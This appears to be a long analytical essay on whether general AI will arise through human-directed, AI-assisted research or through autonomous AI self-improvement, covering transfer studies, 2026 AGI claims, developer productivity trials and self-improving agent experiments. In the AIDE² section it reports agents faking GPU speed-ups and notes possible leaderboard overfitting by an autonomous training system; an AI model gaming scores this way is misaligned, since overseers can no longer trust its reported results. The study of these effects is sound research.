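Eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the Transformer in 2017 for machine translation. Today's leading models are built on this architecture. Its main operation, attention, lets each word in a sentence draw information from every other word. Attention already existed as an addition to networks that read one word at a time. The researchers kept attention and discarded the rest of those networks, which made it possible to process all the words at once and therefore to train much larger models. The ImageNet search did not include attention among its options, so it could never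 have found the Transformer, however long it ran.

Researchers have since run searches that start from the Transformer. An early one, also at Google, found a design that matched the translation quality of the original large model with about 38% fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. The saving was worthwhile, but companies kept building models close to the human design. By the end of 2020, a nearly unchanged Transformer also matched the best networks for images, the search program's main area.

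Part of the explanation may be that a search has to score its candidates with little compute. The ImageNet search trained small networks on small pictures and assumed that the best ones would still work well when enlarged. The Transformer's greatest advantage is how much it improves with size, and a test on small models could easily miss that. The people who chose to pursue the Transformer were also guessing, but they could give reasons for their guess.

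This episode counts against the strongest reading of Clune's prediction. It is much weaker evidence against automated search in general, because the search had so few operations to choose from. A language-model agent that writes its own code can in principle try any operation it can describe.

### Where broad models came from

The largest gain in generality so far came from training on text. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI trained a Transformer, GPT, to predict the next word in about 7,000 unpublished books. After a little extra training for each of twelve language tasks, it beat the best existing systems on nine of them, although many of those systems were built for a single task. Other groups had similar ideas at about the same time. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, trained on about eight million web pages. GPT-3, released in 2020, was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2 and could often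 learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions.

GPT-2 is the closest recorded case of a narrow system becoming general. It was trained for a single function, predicting the next word, and nobody trained it to translate. OpenAI had also tried to remove web pages in languages other than English. GPT-2 could still translate French into English, though badly, apparently because some French remained in the training data.

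Judged by who sets the direction, language models are still a clear case of the assisted route. Researchers chose word prediction because they suspected that doing it well would take many abilities. After each result, people decided to pay for a larger model. They directed the work even though they did not foresee everything the models would be able to do. The models' breadth also came from people, who had written the training text on every subject they cared about. A program that only plays games against itself has no comparably varied material to learn from.

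Narrow AI tools have helped people build more general systems. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to recognise web pages that resembled good reference texts, and used it to help cut 45 terabytes of compressed text, more than any staff could have read, to 570 gigabytes. In 2022, researchers from Microsoft and OpenAI tuned the settings of a small model by automated search, then used them for a model more than 150 times larger. The tuning took about 7% of the computing needed to train the large model once. Google has used a learning program to arrange the components of its AI chips since about 2020. The company reported that the program could do in under six hours what took engineers months, though outside researchers dispute that it beats conventional layout software.

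All three tools made language models cheaper or better, but people came up with the idea of building these models on their own. Without the tools, they would probably have reached the same models later or at higher cost.

### Specialists and generalists in mathematics

If specialised systems can lead to general ability, mathematics is a good field for them to do it in, because they can practise without people marking their work. In 2024, specialised systems were ahead of general ones in this field. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past Mathematical Olympiads, the world's main contest for school students, while the previous best program solved ten. Its language model, trained on about 100 million artificial examples, suggested extra points and lines to draw, and a second program used logic to deduce what followed.

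Later that year, AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's learning method to proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Together, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems from the 2024 Olympiad and scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean first, and one solution took three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

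A year later, general language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal score of 35. They read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limit.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI also sells for filling in forms and making slides, was producing new mathematics. According to its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, up from 83.0% for the company's previous model. It also helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best proven figure had been 246 for more than a decade, until the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. In another proof, Astra improved a term in a bound on large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80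 years.

So general systems overtook narrow ones in a field that suited narrow systems unusually well. This is a problem for the view that general AI will come from combining narrow systems, because the narrow systems did not keep their lead long enough to make combining them worthwhile.

But the two kinds of system were never fully separate. AlphaProof's ideas for proofs came from a network first trained on a wide range of text and code, and the general models gained much of their mathematical skill through the method used to train specialised systems, which is to attempt a problem, check the answer and strengthen whatever worked. Researchers applied this method to the general systems, and nothing in AlphaProof spread into other subjects on its own.

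### Whether narrow training spills over

A system trained heavily on one subject might also improve at others. If this effect were large enough, a company could train a model only on mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check, and the model would also become good at legal work. The autonomous route would then be much easier, because AI could do this kind of training without human judges.

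In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not transferred their gains to other areas. They then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics in different ways. In reinforcement learning, the model attempted problems itself and was rewarded for right answers. In imitation training, it learned to copy a stronger model's worked solutions. The table gives scores in per cent, and its imitation column shows the version that copied long chains of reasoning.

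| Test | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Coding | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Health-care exam questions | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| Questions in a conversation | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |

On four tests that need little reasoning, including the last two in the table, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 45.7 to 53.2. Imitation cut it to 21.1, or to 29.0 when the model copied shorter solutions. The gain from reinforcement learning looks like real spill-over, but about 60% of it came from the conversation test alone. A model that answers only 10% of simple questions about a passage may well understand the passage but fail to reply in the expected form. If so, the training mostly taught it to finish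 an answer properly.

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 openly available models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the fields the models had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. Training on mathematics or code helped with both subjects, but scores on medical, legal, financial and fact-checking questions fell by 0.27 points.

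The results behind these averages vary widely. Outside their own fields, one model lost almost 28 points and another gained 24. Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of one small model themselves, each on 40,000 problems from a single field. None improved significantly outside its field. In the copy trained on mathematics, the gap between mathematics and the other fields widened as training went on, whereas it would have to shrink for a narrow system to become general.

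Other results conflict even on closely related subjects. Hu and colleagues found that training on mathematics improves coding, whereas *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that it helps with puzzles but often makes coding worse. Like Huan and colleagues, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) finds that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves other skills better than imitation does, but it finds only limited gains outside mathematics. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculates guaranteed minimum scores instead of measuring average ones. Nine of its twelve pairs of training and test fields improved on the original model. Mathematics was the best subject to train on, and database queries were the most isolated from the other fields.

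The starting model may explain much of the disagreement. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

It is also unclear how much models learn from this kind of training. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small model gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever of four fields it trained on, including puzzles. Puzzles can hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so the model probably had most of the ability already and training made it use that ability more reliably. Its skill at logic and puzzles, by contrast, improved mainly when it trained on those fields.

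Cheng and colleagues looked at this more directly by classifying the strategies in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. About 13% of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been new to the model, but 16 answers are too few to tell a new strategy from a rare one. Cheng and colleagues explain the spill-over as a change in which existing strategies the model prefers. Such a change can help on one task and hurt on another that needs a strategy the training discouraged.

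Spill-over looks stronger for agents. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) further trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an already capable coding model, on only 1,700 tasks. The model improved on all six agent benchmarks in the study, by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. On a benchmark of software projects lasting several hours, far longer than any training task, it completed five of 20 tasks, up from one. The habits that improved were ones that the training tasks and their rewards favoured. If those habits help an agent finish long tasks of any kind, they could also be valuable in AI research. But experts built the tasks and wrote the hidden checks, and persistence doesn't give an agent the knowledge it needs in a field such as law.

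On this evidence, training on mathematics and code improves a model's performance on related work, and does so fairly unreliably for anything else. All of these experiments began with models that had already learned from a great deal of human text, so they show how a broad model can become somewhat more capable across its range. Nobody has shown anything similar for a system that started out narrow, such as a chess program.

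### Claims that general AI already exists

Some people think the question of which route comes first is already settled because general AI has arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment in Nature by four academics from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science, argues that it does. As Johnson explains in an article for the University of California, they describe three increasingly demanding tiers of evidence. The first requires only an ordinary conversation. The second, the expert tier, includes gold-medal Olympiad results and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the third requires revolutionary discoveries. They hold that current models have reached the first two tiers, and that few humans reach the third.

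Their best argument is that people often demand more of a machine than of a person. No one can do every cognitive task and everyone makes mistakes, yet we still call people generally intelligent. That standard is reasonable as a lower threshold. But many jobs depend on remembering last month's decisions and learning from them, and a model could pass many exams without being able to do this.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The launch materials do not formally include this claim, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called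 AGI "a very poorly defined term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, also announced that AGI had arrived. In Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that Huang offered neither evidence nor a definition. Marcus has his own ten-point definition and thinks Astra meets one or two of the points.

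The most discussed test result comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when the software around the model preserved its reasoning between requests. It scored 62.7% on the standard set-up, where it could keep only the notes it wrote. Critics prefer the lower figure because it allows a fair comparison between companies. The higher figure seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. With its reasoning preserved, Astra finished 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the typical human tester.

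Even so, ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, but its games are closed worlds with fixed rules and goals.

Astra's results are weaker on tests closer to ordinary work. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 61 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the same as OpenAI's previous model, and dropped in the firm's ranking for tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI's launch page lists scores of 41.4% on a test of multi-step business workflows and 59.3% on a test of professional tasks. These scores are hard to reconcile with the economic definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, although they would be easier to interpret beside the scores of human professionals.

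Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, does not think AGI has arrived either. In October 2026 he expected it in two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) lists abilities he said that spring were still missing, including learning continuously from experience, better memory and consistent reasoning. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes the test he proposes. A developer would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no human would pass, so his standard is close to the highest tier in the Nature comment.

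If general AI has arrived, people built it with AI assistance. OpenAI's staff decided to train Astra, on more than 100,000 graphics processors, and later delayed its release for extra safety tests. The most interesting evidence for narrow systems reaching general AI on their own is that earlier models played a significant role in supervising the training, a first for an OpenAI release. The technology writer M.G. Siegler takes this as a reference to recursive self-improvement and thinks it may matter far more than the AGI announcement. He could be right about its importance, but supervising a training run is different from deciding what to train, and in the same month OpenAI said that its staff still made the decisions about research direction and release.

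By the lower threshold in the Nature comment, people have therefore already built general AI with AI assistance. It is still undecided which route will lead to general AI if the term requires top expertise in every field, or the ability to run an economy.

### How far one history can support a forecast

People directed every step towards generality described here. A simple statistical rule, due to the mathematician Laplace, gives an idea of how much this should count. If something has happened on all of *n* occasions, and nothing else is known, the chance that it will fail to happen next time is

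1 / (*n* + 2)

After eight steps that people directed, the chance that something else directs the ninth would be one in ten. With a list of four steps, it would be one in six.

The rule leaves out much of what is known. It treats the steps as alike, but for most of this period no AI system could have chosen a research direction, so the history would look the same whether AI was about to acquire that ability or never would. No reigning world chess champion had lost a standard match to a computer until Garry Kasparov did in 1997. The steadily rising strength of chess programs was a much better guide to that result than the champions' perfect record. For the two routes, the corresponding evidence is how well AI now chooses and judges research, and how quickly it is getting better.

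The two routes are also hard to compare fairly because companies have put far more money and talent into models that people design than into open-ended searches of the kind Clune proposed. The search that held the ImageNet record used 450 processors for a week, while GPT-6 Astra's training used more than 200 times as many processors. The success of human-designed models may therefore partly reflect their larger budgets. But companies had reason to spend this way, since human-directed projects kept producing useful systems at every stage, while an open-ended search might produce nothing for years.

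The history of Go programs is evidence against the literal idea of a narrow system turning itself into a general one. Superhuman Go programs have existed for a decade, and none has become anything else except when researchers rebuilt it. They have no means of widening their own scope, and another decade of playing Go would not give them any. Language-model agents do have some means, because they can write code, run experiments and train other models. If AI systems do reach generality on their own, the process is much more likely to start from these agents than from Go programs.

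It is harder to tell from history how much difference AI assistance made. Measuring this requires people to do comparable work with and without assistance, and nobody built GPT-3 a second time without automated filtering of its training data to see how much longer it would take.

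## Trials of AI assistance for human developers

A trial can compare, on a small scale, how people do similar work with and without AI, a comparison nobody made with GPT-3. AI tools help the assisted route if they speed people up enough to reach general AI while people still direct the research. No trial could cover a project as large as building general AI, so researchers mostly time programmers on tasks that take a few hours.

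*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) cites two early experiments in which AI made developers 56% and 21% faster. But in the first, developers built a very simple web server, and the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training. Other researchers studied real work and found 14% to 51% more output with AI. They measured output in lines of code or finished changes to a program, and AI can increase both without making developers more productive, by writing wordier code or splitting one change into several.

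### METR's 2025 trial

To avoid these problems, Becker and colleagues at METR used real tasks that developers defined in advance. They recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code.

The developers listed tasks that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

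| Estimate | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' belief afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time, so AI very probably slowed these developers down, but by an uncertain amount.

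Screen recordings suggest some reasons for the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI also slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best, where they needed the least help. Becker and colleagues warned that AI might well speed people up on new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might do so even on the projects studied. The result is therefore a poor guide to current tools.

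### The February 2026 follow-up

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include zero.

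METR still thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that the trial missed much of the benefit. Participants had to be willing to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing share of developers refused. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Another completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

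A trial can miss a large speedup if developers leave out the tasks that AI helps with. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI makes no difference to five of them and does the other five four times faster. All ten take 20 hours without AI and 12.5 hours with it, so AI makes the developer 1.6 times as fast. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the measured effect is zero.

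The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to estimate the size of this bias. The speed-up was 6% in the whole sample and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. TFD then assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains, which raised the estimate to about 20%. This is a sensible rough check, but the missing tasks may not resemble any in the sample. They could include tasks that AI speeds up tenfold, from 20 hours to two.

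Some bias of this kind existed from the start. A participant in the 2025 trial writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The bias gets worse as AI improves, because developers give up more by working without it.

METR is considering other designs, but each has drawbacks. Higher pay and shorter experiments might persuade more people to follow the rules, but would cost more. If everyone did the same set tasks, nobody could withhold any, but the tasks would be less like real work. METR could also assign each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI, but this would put off even more of the keenest AI users.

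### Trials with newer models

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that comes closer to AI research. It tested how quickly people could reproduce published results from 20 papers in machine learning and social science. Five people made 25 attempts with an agent running GPT-5.4 and 25 without AI. The attempts without AI took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of those attempts reached the three-hour limit and none of the assisted ones did.

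In 19 of the 25 assisted attempts, the agent did all the work once a person had started it. That person could have done something else meanwhile, so the saving in human time may be much greater than the saving in total time. However, all five participants were co-authors of the paper, and there were no verified results to check their answers against. Reproducing a result is also unusually well defined for a research task, since the original paper supplies both the question and the expected answer.

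It is less clear that each better model makes developers faster still. On 12 June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, creating a natural experiment. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had been using Fable 5 with 8,908 who used the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua measured the share of proposed code changes that became part of a project within a week. For the Fable 5 users, this share was only 1.4 percentage points higher when they had access to the model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In ordinary model upgrades, developers who switched to a newer model completed 2.4% more changes a week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

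These measures could easily miss a real improvement. More than 90% of the changes went through anyway, and in a sample Hua examined, developers had approved 95% of the completed changes themselves. Counting changes also treats a one-line fix and a major new feature alike, so the count would stay the same if people gave the better model bigger jobs. Hua's result is a reason to doubt that every benchmark gain directly speeds up research, but it doesn't mean AI is no help, because both groups were using it.

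Reviews of the wider literature do not settle how large the benefit is. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomised, but the studies took place in very different settings and the latest is from 2025. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) counted 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes across the studies they reviewed, while a single study typically uses about five.

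### METR's survey of technical workers

Surveys are cheaper than trials and do not require anyone to work without AI. METR published a survey in May 2026 in which 349 technical workers answered questions about their use of AI between February and April. They included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers.

METR asked people separately about speed and value. For speed, it asked how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI. For value, its questions included how long people would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of them, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the question. People thought their gains in value were growing, from 1.3 times in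 March 2025 to 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

The sample was far from random. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and its own staff and their contacts were much more likely to respond. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could look at the public work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

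### Why reported and measured gains differ

People can be right about how much time AI saves them and still overestimate how much more they achieve, because AI changes which tasks they choose. In a note on measuring productivity, METR gives the example of an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four hours changing code. AI speeds up only the coding, and the engineer still spends four hours on each task, so the number of code changes rises. METR assumes that the value of a day's work is the square root of (documents × code changes), so extra code changes add less value without extra documents to go with them.

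| Measure | Code changes 2 times faster | Code changes 5 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the tasks of a day before AI | 1.33 times faster | 1.67 times faster |
| Value of a day's work | 1.41 times higher | 2.24 times higher |
| Time saved on the tasks of a day with AI | 1.5 times faster | 3 times faster |

Someone who thinks about their current tasks will give the highest of the three figures. The survey answers fit this pattern, since respondents reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

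The difference is greatest when people take on tasks they would never have done by hand, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. METR's staff call these "Cadillac tasks". METR also had a language model read 5,305 transcripts of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long as the work took with AI. But about half of a sample of eight finished pieces of work wouldn't have been done without AI, so METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

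Changes in task choice cannot explain the developers' error in the 2025 trial, because they fixed their tasks in advance and were estimating time. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they were wrong about the effect of AI. That effect is hard to judge partly because a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may have made it seem faster.

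The developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but they were working at about 0.84 times their usual speed, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. If people exaggerated as much in 2026, the real gains would be small, since dividing the survey's gains in value by 1.5 gives 0.9 to 1.3. There is no particular reason to expect the same error with different tools and a different question, but an error of that size would make a reported doubling weak evidence. METR has criticised Anthropic's staff polls partly for this reason.

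### From faster developers to a faster laboratory

Even an accurate measure of how much AI speeds up individual developers would not show how much faster a laboratory makes progress, because experiments also need computing power. If a laboratory's chips can run at most 20 experiments a week, preparing 40 helps only if its researchers can pick the better 20.

Faster coding can also create more work elsewhere. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that people may spend more of their time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. Checking is harder if they don't understand the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer-science students, those who used coding agents were more productive at first, but they understood their programs less well and had more trouble extending them. Experienced researchers might do better, though they would also work with much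 larger programs.

Trials of individual developers can also underestimate AI's effect on a laboratory. In METR's trials, people completed tasks largely one at a time, whereas an employee can now run several agents at once. Among the seven METR staff, the one with the largest time savings also ran the most agents in parallel. A company might also reorganise its teams around agents, and a trial of individuals would not measure any benefit from this.

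### Speed and the choice of direction

These trials can show whether and how much AI assistance helps with the tasks and tools tested. The evidence from 2026 suggests that it often helps, with the clearest gain on a well-defined task. But the trials cannot show whether people will keep setting the direction of research, because people set it before the timing began, as a fair comparison of times requires. METR's developers listed their tasks before the coin flip, and Nadgir and colleagues chose which results to reproduce.

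To test how well AI chooses research directions, researchers could let it pick projects for a randomly selected group of teams and compare their results with those of teams that chose their own. This would take much longer than a few hours per task, and a laboratory would have to risk part of its budget on the AI's choices.

For now, the evidence on whether people or AI choose the goals and methods comes from records of real projects. *Atria Dawn* (2026) analyses 769 task records from 56 people who built a language model with AI agents. AI proposed 55% of the methods but only 17% of the goals, and people made the final choice for 86% of methods and 93% of goals. The records are self-reported, and choosing an AI's proposal counted as a human decision even if the person gave it little thought. Still, they suggest that people can depend heavily on AI while still choosing the goals themselves.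 Participants said they could not have done a third of the completed AI-assisted tasks without AI, and people made the final choice of goal in 95% of those tasks.

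## Experiments with AI systems doing AI research on their own

In the *Atria Dawn* project, people worked alongside their agents and chose most of the goals. Other researchers have run experiments in which people prepare a task, start the AI and then leave it to work alone for hours or weeks. These experiments come closest to testing the autonomous route on a small scale. They differ mainly in how much of the research people leave to the AI.

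Almost all of this work is bounded, Chen and colleagues' term for work in which the system cannot change how its results are judged, although it could in open-ended self-improvement. Only 139 of the 1,250 papers they surveyed were about automating research itself.

They also found that systems in one line of work had become less autonomous. Language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and trying sometimes makes their answers worse. Almost all the newer systems of this kind therefore check their answers against something external, for example by running the code, which has made them more reliable.

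In September 2026, Yi Duan and colleagues proposed a finer scale with five levels, which Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* outlines. At the lower levels, people lead development. At higher levels, AI finds its own weaknesses and decides how to fix them, and eventually it also improves how it improves itself. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford told Live Science that such a gradual handover might never produce an obvious "last" model built by humans. The levels measure only autonomy, so a system could rank high on the scale while its gains were too small to measure. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats the strength of the evidence separately.

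### Searching for better programs

In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, AI does only a small part of the research process. People choose a problem and write an evaluator that automatically scores any proposed program. A language model then suggests changes to a program, the evaluator scores the results, and the best programs become starting points for more changes.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best known method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up one operation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini, so it helped speed up the training of the models it relies on, though people had picked the problem.

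Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has applied a similar idea to the training code of a small language model, in five-minute experiments. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that efforts to have AI models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

The same kind of search can also work on an agent's own software. The best-known early example is the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), which Clune helped to develop. It replaces the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required with tests, and it keeps an archive of agents. Each round has four steps:

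1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants so far.
2. The parent proposes a change to its own code, such as a better tool for editing files, and makes it. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, such as fixing real bugs.
4. If its score shows that it can still do the job, it joins the archive. Otherwise the program discards it.

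The archive keeps mediocre agents as well as the best one, because a mediocre agent sometimes has better descendants. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a test made from real bug reports, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model and the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents stayed the same.

A self-improvement loop works only if the model is good enough. *Dalek* (2026) describes an older system, STOP, in which a program for improving other programs was run on its own code. The program's average performance rose from round to round when it used GPT-4 and fell when it used weaker models.

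### Eight days of improving a research agent

The Darwin Gödel Machine selects agents for their programming ability, on the assumption that a better programmer is also better at reprogramming itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a two-loop system from the company Weco AI that instead selects agents for their ability to do AI research.

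In the inner loop of AIDE², a research agent receives some code and a way of scoring it, and edits the code until it has spent a fixed sum of money. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent. AIDE² then tests the rewritten agent on a range of tasks, including training models, solving programming-contest puzzles and improving other agents' instructions. If its average score beats the best so far, the next rewrite starts from it. The research agent has no access to the data that determine this score, which makes cheating harder, and the fixed budget prevents it from scoring higher just by spending more.

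In eight days, AIDE²'s outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, past the 0.749 of Weco's production agent, which people had taken two years to develop. Gains became less frequent as the run went on, with two rewrites accepted in the first six steps, five in the next 79, and none in the last 14. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites.

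Most of the improvements changed how the agent used its budget. The original agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, while the final one switches between five strategies, ranging from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites. The final agent also reads short summaries instead of rereading its entire history, which made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the test benchmarks. These are useful but ordinary advances, since engineers who build agents work on the same problems.

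The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike any of the selection tasks. However, the version from step 47 did better than the final agent on two of the four, so the last two accepted rewrites had raised the grade without making the agent better at everything.

The final agent also cheated less on a separate test, in which agents tried to make code for graphics processors run faster. The speed-ups were not real in 55% of 38 cases for the original agent, 39% for the production agent and 32% for the final agent. The production and final agents differed by only about three cases.

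Throughout the eight days, the production agent proposed the rewrites, improving another agent and never itself. For progress to accelerate, the improved agents would also have to be better at improving agents, and Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately. They put the version from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and compared these with three runs under the production agent. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782, respectively. The step-47 version seemed to reach that level sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but three runs on each side are too few to tell.

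The comparison between eight days and two years overstates what the loop achieved, because the production agent that drove it already contained those two years of work. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) suggests reporting two numbers for every result of this kind, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported. AIDE² imported a great deal, including the Claude and Gemini models that wrote all the code.

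A loop may also do no better than simply trying many times. *Dalek* cites a study in which automatically rewriting an agent's software did not consistently beat giving the agent more computing power for each task, when both had the same budget. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) tested a coding agent that wrote control programs for a simulated robot. In each round, one program was a revision of the previous one and another was written from scratch. The revision did better in 26 of 34 rounds. But the fresh attempts varied widely, from 4 to 44 successes out of 45 in one case, and in three of eight campaigns the best fresh attempt beat the best revision. Building on earlier work made progress steadier, but it didn't clearly lead to a better final program.

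### Training a 30-billion-parameter model

Unlike AIDE², which left the underlying models unchanged, *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) gave AI control over part of a model's training. The Amazon team's system worked on post-training, the stage that improves a model's skills after its initial training on text, for an NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters. It ran for four rounds over several weeks without human intervention.

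In each round, eight identical agents received copies of the same training code. One used it unchanged, to show how much scores vary by chance, and the other seven each tried a different kind of change, for example to the mix of training data. They launched the training runs, fixed whatever broke and evaluated the models. A separate agent collected the results, and another used them to rewrite the plan for the next round.

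The resulting model scored 0.86 in a public logic puzzle contest and ranked eighth of about 4,000. The best human entry scored 0.87. The system checked the public leaderboard after every round, so it may have partly fitted its choices to the leaderboard score.

At first, the system used its own internal test to find the type of puzzle with the weakest results and tried to raise that score. In later rounds, the internal score reached record highs and accuracy on equation puzzles rose from about 65% to as much as 82%, but the contest score did not change. The system concluded that its internal test had become misleading and began to look for changes that might lower the internal score and raise the contest score.

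Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery, because the system changed what it counted as evidence. That is certainly more than most bounded systems do, but the system kept its goal and replaced only a faulty measure of it. People had written rules that the system could not edit, which made the leaderboard the final standard and required the system to watch for gaps between the two scores.

People also had to redesign the loop. The team's first version had separate agents for data, training and evaluation, which passed unfinished work to one another as a human research team would. It failed, apparently because errors and chance variations accumulated. Agents that each did the whole job worked better, which is weak evidence against using a network of specialists to automate AI research.

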